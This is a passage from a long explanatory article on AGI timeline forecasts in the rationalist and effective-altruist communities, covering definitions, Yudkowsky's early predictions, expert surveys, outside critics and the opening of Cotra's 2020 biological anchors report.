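# AGI timelines in the rationalist and effective-altruist communities, and what outside critics have said of them

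## What an AGI timeline says, and who gives and criticises them

An AGI timeline is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can do. A full timeline gives a probability for each future year, though people usually quote a single date. Many of the best-known timelines come from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists. Some of their members were publishing dates in the 1990s, before either community had a name. For much of the 2010s and early 2020s, the prominent estimates centred on years decades away, but many have since moved much closer. According to Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years.

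Critics have called these estimates too early, too late, impossible to make, and not forecasts at all. Whether these criticisms are fair depends on what the forecaster was predicting and how confident they said they were, but people tend to leave out both when they repeat a date.

### The two communities

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009, using posts from a blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing since 2006. One motive, according to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, was that better reasoning would help people think about AI. The guide also describes users' habit of putting numbers on beliefs, such as giving something a 1% chance or lower where others might call it extremely unlikely. That habit partly explains why the community produces dated,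 numerical forecasts. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to keep AI safe once it is smarter than people.

Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Their best-known source of AI timelines is the funder Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has funded AI safety work since 2015. When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The movement's careers adviser, 80,000 Hours, shifted most of its new work towards AGI in 2025.

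Money and friendships connect the two groups. A history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists $760,000 from Open Philanthropy to LessWrong and its parent organisation by July 2022. When Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out to judge how soon AI might change the world, the technical advisers he spoke to most were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, so these communities also overlap with the AI industry.

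Neither community has an official timeline, so "the rationalists think AGI is coming in year X" is nearly always shorthand for one person's estimate or the middle of a widely spread set. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) said there was "no consensus" even within MIRI. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit on existential risk asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave years from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026). Commenters objected that the guest list leaned towards one cluster of effective altruists and under-represented MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. On the same forum, one user commenting on the late-2025 post *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by 2035 at well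 under 1 in 10,000.

### What is supposed to arrive

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work in many fields at least as well as people can. OpenAI's founding charter has a similar definition. These definitions have the advantage that work can be measured. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that economic value is not a cognitive property, so such a definition mixes what a machine can do with what it costs to use.

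Another common target is high-level machine intelligence, which people often loosely call human-level. Müller and Bostrom (2014), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, coined the term for a survey of experts because they thought "artificial general intelligence" would tie their questionnaire to a particular camp. They meant a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Later surveys of AI researchers kept the name but extended the definition to every task, so two dates for "high-level machine intelligence" may refer to different things.

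Effective altruists have often preferred a target that doesn't compare AI with the human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added more concrete tests, any one of which would probably be enough. These included AI being able to perform the jobs that then made up the majority of full-time employment, at about the cost of employing people, and AI being able to do everything human scientists do in developing some other world-changing technology. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a looser requirement than AGI, so a system that was superhuman at a few branches of science and useless at everything else could qualify.

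"Transformative" does not always imply the looser requirement, though. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses the word for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. By that definition, a machine that clearly outperformed people but cost too much to run would not count. A good part of the gap between the paper's figure of under 1% by 2043 and Karnofsky's 2016 figure of at least 10% within 20 years comes from the different definitions, though the three writers may well have disagreed on substance too.

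The choice of target can shift a forecast by a few years or by decades. The 2026 summit survey defined AGI as the ability to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. One respondent would have answered one to three years sooner had the question covered only computer work, because the respondent expected robots to take longer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, which they take full automation to require. That explanation is doubtful, because respondents were told in both cases to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the gap looks like an effect of wording. That is, if anything, a stronger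 reason for caution about quoting either date alone.

Ord's preferred threshold is roughly the point at which AI could take over the world or has doubled the pace of technological progress. One reader complained that people would argue for years about whether AI had reached it, and Ord accepted that it was vague. But a more precise threshold, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, also has a drawback. It makes the forecast depend on the last 1%, some of which people might keep for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with how powerful AI has become.

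### Reading a probability distribution over years

Some forecasters rely on surveys or prediction markets. Others extrapolate a trend, and several influential estimates use the trend in training compute. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters also speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method halves the arithmetic needed, the same hardware supplies twice the effective compute.

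Whatever the method, the honest output is a spread of probability over years. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 11% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% |
| 4 | 8% | 28% |
| 5 | 7% | 35% |
| 6 to 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 9 to 15 | 17% | 67% |
| 16 to 25 | 12% | 79% |
| 26 to 40 | 11% | 90% |
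| Later, or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, the mode, is year 3. The median, by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is year 8. The 90th percentile is year 40. The distribution is right-skewed, with probability concentrated in the early years and a long tail of later ones. An average would not be useful, because the last row includes "never".

Suppose three people who all hold exactly these beliefs talk to a journalist. The first says AGI is imminent, because the most likely year is three years away and there is a better than one-in-three chance of AGI within five. The second uses the median and says about a decade. The third says it could take a lifetime, because there is a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 40 years. None of them has lied, but "imminent" is the hardest answer to defend, because it leaves out the 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived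 by the end of year 3.

The median of such a forecast can also move later just because time passes. If three years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster drops the probability assigned to those years and scales up the rest to total 100%. This puts the new median at about year 12 on the original count. The median was eight years away at the start and is now nine years away. The original table already implied this shift, so a later date is not by itself an admission of error, though from outside it looks like a prophet postponing the date.

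Ord describes a real forecast with this shape, made by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, whose title named the most likely year, not the median. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks much of the public disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of curves like this one. In his view, most people take a named year as the date from which they may start complaining if the AI hasn't arrived, though academics may hope they will take it as a median.

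### Timeline, takeoff and catastrophe

A timeline ends when AI reaches the stated level. How fast AI improves after that is a separate question, which forecasters call takeoff. Someone can expect AGI soon and slow improvement afterwards, or AGI late and fast improvement. The *Quick Polls* give a rough illustration. EA Forum users who voted gave a median of 2035 for AI doing the intellectual work of human experts and 2038.5 for the singularity, loosely the point at which change becomes explosive. LessWrong users, answering similar questions in 2023, had given an earlier date for expert-level AI, 2030, and a later one for the singularity, 2040.

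The probability of catastrophe is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. In the 2026 summit survey, the median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Critics often conflate the questions. Even a good argument that powerful AI would be easy to control does not change when AGI is likely to arrive, and evidence that AGI is close does not show that it will be deadly.

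### Acting on a 10% chance

Karnofsky wrote in a 2016 essay that he saw no data or arguments that justified confidence about timelines. He still put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, and treated that as an important reason to make AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy. These positions are consistent. In Ord's example, a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should prepare, even while expecting that it won't erupt. The decision depends on the probability multiplied by the stakes, how long preparation takes, and whether it would help.

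The 10% estimate could still be wrong. Karnofsky admitted that it came largely from undocumented conversations, and Open Philanthropy itself described the view as "very contentious". A critic could reasonably reply that the real figure is one in ten thousand, but replying only that AGI will probably take longer than 20 years does not challenge Karnofsky's view, since he thought so too.

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) justified the shift on the ground that AGI was plausible by 2030, and called it a bet that might fail. In January 2026 the organisation changed the wording to "within the next decade". A footnote explained that it now put more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, and less than half on either period. Ord suspects that some people working on AI risk have slid from hedging against early arrival into betting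 on it. One of Ord's commenters defended the emphasis on early arrival, arguing that work aimed at it faces less competition and carries over better if AGI turns out to be late.

### Four kinds of criticism

A familiar criticism of AGI timelines is that they put too much probability on early years. Karnofsky quotes a well-known version from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attached a number to their criticism, which makes it much easier to check, as long as it is checked against the outcome they forecast and not one defined by someone else.

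The communities' estimates have also been criticised as too late. Yudkowsky made this criticism of Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's main timelines report in 2020. As he recalls the exchange in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, "your timelines are too long". This criticism from an insider bears on any claim that the communities always err towards alarm.

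A broader objection than Yudkowsky's "I don't know" is that nobody can know. The EA Forum user who gave AGI by 2035 less than a 1-in-10,000 chance argued this at length. Asked for a median year, the user drew random numbers instead, got 2158 and then 2083, and asked why anyone's method should do better. The objection rests on the physicist David Deutsch's argument that predicting the content of a future discovery would mean having already made it. This is a serious argument against a confident median, but it is hard to reconcile with odds of 1 in 10,000, because ruling out a whole decade that firmly requires knowing a good deal about what remains to be discovered.

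The last criticism is that a timeline is not really a forecast, whatever date it gives. Critics may mean that it is a prophecy, a sales pitch, or a story that readers have mistaken for a prediction. They may also mean that its range is so wide that no outcome could count against it. Ord partly concedes this last point, imagining a policy-maker who hears Kokotajlo's distribution explained and concludes that he has "no idea when it will happen". Under the invented table above, arrival in year 2 and arrival in year 60 would both be unsurprising. But its author has still committed to a 20% chance of arrival within three years, which is very different from 1 in 10,000, and a series of such forecasts about nearer milestones can be scored. Sarma and colleagues report that the field has few resolved forecasts to score so far.

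## Dates given before 2020, and the objection that AGI was too distant to worry about

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the first dated forecasts from what became the rationalist community, and they were far too early. He posted most of them between the ages of 18 and 22 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose group of technological optimists. He was forecasting the Singularity, which Yudkowsky (2000) defined in *The Plan to Singularity* as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. AGI only has to match people, so he presumably expected it no later than the Singularity.

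### Yudkowsky's dates from 1997 to 2002

In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, a message to the list, Yudkowsky (1997) gave 2008 as the most probable year, by a calculation he called his oddest yet. As he remembered it, the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected in about 1980 that human-equivalent AI would arrive in 2035, and by 1995 the expected date had moved up to 2020. The date was then 25 years off. If it kept moving a year earlier every year, the gap would shrink by two years annually and close in twelve and a half years.

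The programmer Hal Finney, a fellow list member, doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. In his experience, the Singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, as AI had since the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that the old forecasts were "wild optimism", not extrapolations from past progress. The distinction is fair, but his own extrapolation used two data points, the first of which he quoted from memory.

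In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), Yudkowsky estimated that other AI researchers would need until 2020 if he wasn't running the work. He said he would like to have it done by 2005, which was a wish rather than a prediction. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and said this was "not the most likely date". He thought he had to meet that deadline to beat more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom), which he expected to wipe out humanity if it came first.

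His actual predictions were not much later, though. In January 2001, a correspondent pointed out that his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 to 2008, and Yudkowsky (2001) explained why in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*. Mainly, he had stopped imagining a project for the whole human race and had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain uses most of its parallel capacity for steps that a fast chip could do one after another. Nanotechnology and commercial AI had also moved faster than he expected. Finally, he was now asking how soon he would need to act to be ahead of the Singularity, which is a sensible question for a planner but is not evidence of when the Singularity will happen.

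That October, in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) put a 90% probability on the Singularity arriving between 2005 and 2020, or by 2025 if nobody organised a drive for it. He thought a date of 2050 was absurd and not worth planning for, barring nuclear war or a crusade against machines. He added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) kept the range of 2005 to 2020 and said 2008 to 2015 was the likelier part of it.

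Yudkowsky was wrong, as both 2020 and 2025 passed without an AI that was smarter than people across the board. A forecaster who gives 90% ranges should miss one in ten of them, so a single miss would be forgivable, but calling 2050 absurd was a much stronger claim than a 90% range supports. He had based the early date mainly on confidence in his own design, which did not produce an AI.

### Refusing to name a year

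Yudkowsky later told readers to regard anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. By 2021 he had stopped giving years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an attack on Open Philanthropy's estimates, he described naming particular years as cognitively harmful. He feared that if he turned his intuitions into probabilities, the probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions, and he thought timelines were bad for people's mental health. But he conceded in the same passage that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". That forecast is specific enough to conflict with a median of 2050, but too vague to score against any earlier date.

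In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued for acting without knowing when AGI would arrive. He began with an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting among calm strangers mostly stayed put because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm works by making it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for AGI, since even experts often think a technology is decades off when it is about five years away. His examples included Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years and then flew in 1903. He answered the objection that AGI was too distant for useful work by pointing to technical papers that described work that could already be done.

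A user of the forum MetaFilter retorted that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been said to be ten years away for longer than the user had been alive. Yudkowsky's examples are technologies that did arrive, which are easy to find in hindsight. They show that a feeling of distance is weak evidence of distance, but not that AGI is near, and a sceptic could compile an equally good list of technologies that felt close and never came. However, the charge that AI forecasts have always been too optimistic is weaker than it sounds. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later accounts often exaggerate it. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as even a medium-term prospect.

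#### The bet with Bryan Caplan

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that many people have since treated as his real forecast. Caplan (2017) published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

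Without interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he should take the bet only if he puts the chance of extinction above 50%. But he can invest Caplan's money for 13 years. If he earns 3% a year above inflation, he needs to set aside only about $136 at the start to cover the $200, and he breaks even at a 27% chance of extinction. At 5.5%, he breaks even with no chance of extinction, which is why Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that rate. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

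Yudkowsky explained that he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won every public bet he had made. He proposed to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on humanity's survival. He wrote that the bet therefore did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance", but added that, when he imagined what to ask of Caplan's luck, getting past 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), read the bet as 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". The bet does not support a much stronger reading. It shows that Yudkowsky took extinction in the 2020s seriously, but it does not give his median estimate.

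The bet is also about extinction, not AGI. If people are still alive in January 2030, Caplan wins, even if AGI arrived in 2028 and did no harm. His victory would therefore not by itself show that anyone's AGI forecast was too early. Caplan later took a similar bet with Greg Colburn, whom he called the first person other than Yudkowsky to try, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

#### The kindergarten remark

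In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he guessed scaling ChatGPT would not produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long from there. Parents conceiving that day, he wrote, might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A child conceived then would be born in September 2023 and start kindergarten in the autumn of 2028 or 2029. If "a fair chance" means about half, his median for AI killing everyone was around the end of 2028. But the phrase could also mean 30% or 70%, and he softened it with a "may", so nobody can score the prediction. Oddly, he meant it to calm people who were overexcited about AI.

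Both statements point to the late 2020s, well before the 2050 date he was criticising others for giving, though neither is a published timeline. In 2025 one of his critics complained that he had pushed back hard on long timelines but barely at all on very short ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had always been telling people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs". He has kept to that advice since. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that it may take another ten years or the breakthrough may come tomorrow.

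### Garfinkel's review of the record

The fullest criticism of these dates came from inside effective altruism. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) in response to Yudkowsky's recent statements that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought these statements were scaring newcomers who had no way to check them, and that looking at Yudkowsky's past forecasts would help them decide how far to trust him.

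The two clearest failures on the list were Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, by default, destroy humanity, and his 2001 belief that a small team at his institute would build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's account of the second matches what Yudkowsky was posting at the time. Garfinkel also discussed a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson in which Yudkowsky pictured AGI as "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a few programmers with a deep insight and little computing power. Progress since then had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, so Garfinkel judged this picture very likely wrong, though not yet refuted. The picture matters for timelines because, if AGI can be built that way, trends in hardware and spending will give no warning of it.

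Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the bad predictions deliberately and had not reread everything he summarised, and he put the chance that he would need to correct something at about 50%. He also acknowledged that it might be unfair to bring up what a 20-year-old had written, but thought the old belief in imminent doom from nanotechnology was still informative because it was so similar to the new one about AI.

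Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, disliked the method. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people without one have never made a large claim. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's ideas over the previous decade. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed discounting his stated probabilities while keeping his worldview. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected that probabilities matter a great deal to people who are spending money. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing pandemics that threaten humanity is worth about a ten-thousandth of what it would be otherwise.

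Garfinkel and Ngo were largely answering different questions. Yudkowsky can be an unusually original thinker even if his dates deserve no extra weight, and Garfinkel said in the comments that he did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly. His review gives good reason to distrust a date that rests on Yudkowsky's word. It has much less bearing on estimates that other people made later by other methods, and very little on whether Yudkowsky was right to call those estimates too late.

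### What LessWrong users expected

LessWrong's users did not share Yudkowsky's early dates. Scott Alexander ran most of the site's early surveys, which asked when the Singularity would occur. The later ones asked respondents to assume that a Singularity would happen and give the year it was equally likely to fall before or after. People who thought a Singularity too unlikely to be worth considering could leave the answer blank.

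| Survey | People who took it | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | not reported |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 2060 to 2150 |
| 2016 | about 3,000 | 2080 | not reported |

The median stayed more than half a century away throughout. In 2011 three-quarters of those who answered gave 2050 or later, the date that Yudkowsky had thought absurd ten years before. The question left out people who expected no Singularity, which makes the median earlier than the whole community's would have been. It also asked about the Singularity rather than AGI, which makes the median later, at least among people who expected a gap between the two. The respondents were volunteers on a website, not forecasters with a track record. Still, their answers are the best evidence of what ordinary members of the community believed at the time, and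 they do not show a community expecting AGI imminently. By 2023, as noted in the first section, the equivalent median had moved earlier, to 2040.

### The Müller and Bostrom survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, their term for a machine that could do most human jobs. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

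| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

*Median answers in each group.*

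The survey's widely quoted date of 2040 was strongly influenced by people who attended conferences on AGI. They made up over 40% of the sample and had presumably gone because they thought AGI achievable. Of the 100 most-cited researchers, whose opinion a sceptic would care about most, only 29 answered, and they said 2050. Those with no interest in the question may well have been the ones who didn't answer. Even so, the leading researchers' date was only ten years later than the conference attendees'.

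Bostrom printed these medians in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the risk from AI to a wide audience. He warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable, and concluded only that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and might come much sooner or much later. He thought the experts had put too little probability on late dates, and that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. His case for worrying rested on what would happen after such a machine arrived and on how long it might take to prepare.

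### Open Philanthropy's one in ten

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky estimated for Open Philanthropy that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but he gave no median date. He said the 10% figure had moderate robustness, and he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. Giving both figures was unusual but useful, because readers could see how far he thought further argument could move him.

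Deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn from examples, had recently made fast progress on several problems that had once looked unrelated. Karnofsky reasoned that a handful of broadly applicable methods might be enough for a very wide range of intellectual work. He connected this with a hunch that the brain itself reuses a small set of basic algorithms for different kinds of thinking. If that was right, progress could come quickly across many fields at once, and the number of human skills AI had yet to match would be a poor guide to how long AGI would take.

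He did not claim that this settled the matter, and he warned that the friends who had advised him were fairly junior and not a representative sample of the field. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned a short study of timelines from Muehlhauser, who recommended forecasting what machines would be able to do rather than how they would do it, because he thought economic incentives made capabilities easier to predict than technical solutions. This advice helps forecasters avoid Yudkowsky's 2001 mistake of basing a forecast on one particular design.

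### Mars, centuries and a survey of fellows

Outsiders had been saying for some time that AGI was a long way off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) in response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had put the Singularity at about 2045. Aaronson granted that superintelligent AI might exist within a century but thought it less likely than enthusiasts supposed. When he talked with Yudkowsky on a podcast in 2009, he said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but he was radically uncertain how long it would take and thought it might take thousands of years. Aaronson recounts in *On being wrong about AI* that rationalists later ridiculed him for this. Uncertainty that wide is hard to refute, but it should have included some probability that superhuman AI would arrive within 20 years.

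The objection became much more prominent after *Superintelligence* appeared and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking began warning about AI in the press. In *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had failed to distinguish real advances in one narrow part of the field from the far larger problem of building a machine with intentions of its own. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he argued that when a person can label a photograph, we rightly assume that the person also knows what the objects in it are for, but we wrongly assume the same of a machine that has learned only to label. He added that people expect exponential trends to continue when many of them level off, and that new technology takes far longer to deploy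 than its inventors imagine. On 1 January 2018 he made several dated predictions, including that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said that evil AI might be hundreds of years away and that there was no productive way to work on the problem yet. The second claim is the stronger objection, because a problem can be distant and still worth starting on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. In his view, AI researchers were already working towards AGI.

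Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. He polled the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are established researchers elected to that honour. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. One fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never." Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

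Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni's survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, so it could not support the headline's claim that experts did not see it as a threat. Answering "more than 25 years" did not imply a lack of concern, since Russell had given that answer himself. Etzioni had also written as if Bostrom's case depended on an early date, so they quoted Bostrom's remark that the experts' median estimates gave too little weight to late arrival. They added that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed the most-cited researchers in the field, more than half of whom saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or catastrophic.

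Another problem with Etzioni's question was that each fellow had to choose a single answer. Someone who agreed with Karnofsky that there was a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years would have ticked "more than 25 years". Someone whose median was 2050 would have ticked the same box as someone who expected to wait until 2500. Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would have ticked it too, because they put high-level machine intelligence at 2040 and gave superintelligence only a 75% chance of following within 30 years of that. The two surveys therefore barely conflict, and only the quarter of fellows who said "never" clearly disagreed with what the communities had published.

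### Whom the critics were answering

Some people, including the young Yudkowsky, did say that AGI was imminent. Another was the entrepreneur Peter Voss, who in 2007 predicted it in under ten years and probably under five, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Musk wrote in November 2014 that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. But the dates in general circulation were later. Even Bailey's fairly teasing report on the 2007 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's own institute ran, gave the date as 2030 or "by 2050 at the latest" (*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, 2007).

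Brooks said plainly that he was responding to newspaper articles and to famous people who did not work in AI. His essay was a reasonable answer to Musk, whose ten years ended without the danger he had described. But neither Bostrom nor Karnofsky had made the claim Brooks disputed. Ng's remark has the same problem. Etzioni did challenge a published survey, but no answer to the question he asked could have contradicted it.

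Brooks and Ng did disagree with the published numbers, whether or not they had read them. Someone who thinks there is nothing to worry about for a few hundred years cannot also accept a 10% chance by 2036, or a median of 2080. They could have challenged Karnofsky's figure directly by giving their own probability and explaining why a few general methods would not be enough. Brooks came closest, with his argument that skill at one task is a poor guide to general competence. Neither he nor Ng gave a probability, so it is impossible to say how wrong they thought Karnofsky was. By 2025 the best-known sceptics were arguing for timelines of decades, and hardly anyone still defended timelines of centuries.

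## The 2020 biological anchors report and its median of about 2050

In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) within 20 years at 10% or more, without giving a median. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates when somebody will be able to afford the computation needed to train such a system. Its model gave a 50% chance by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

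She posted it on LessWrong that September as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". She also wrote that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked readers not to share its graphs on social media.

Karnofsky had defined transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Cotra quantified this as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her model estimates only when one project could afford to train a single AI model with that effect. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, she thought a collection of interacting systems might well have that effect sooner. She saw the date for a single large training run mainly as an upper bound, found other reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and settled on using it as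 a central estimate.

### From a brain to a training bill

The calculation starts with how much computing the human brain does. An earlier Open Philanthropy report had estimated this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Cotra used 10¹⁵. The brain has roughly 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each connection fires about once a second, and each firing is worth perhaps one operation. Human designs tend to be less efficient than biological ones, so she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶.

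That is only the cost of running the model. Training costs vastly more, and Cotra estimated it by multiplying three quantities:

training compute = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per example) × (number of examples)

A second of experience is what a person takes in during one second. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience the model must process before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word of a customer-service call gives feedback almost at once, while running a company might give none for years. The number of examples depends on the model's size. Cotra expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers, or parameters, and assumed, based on existing networks, that doubling the parameters would require about 1.7 times as many examples. These assumptions gave about 22 trillion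 examples. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, was trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into three hypotheses, which make up half of the six biological anchors. The other three estimate training compute in different ways.

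| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
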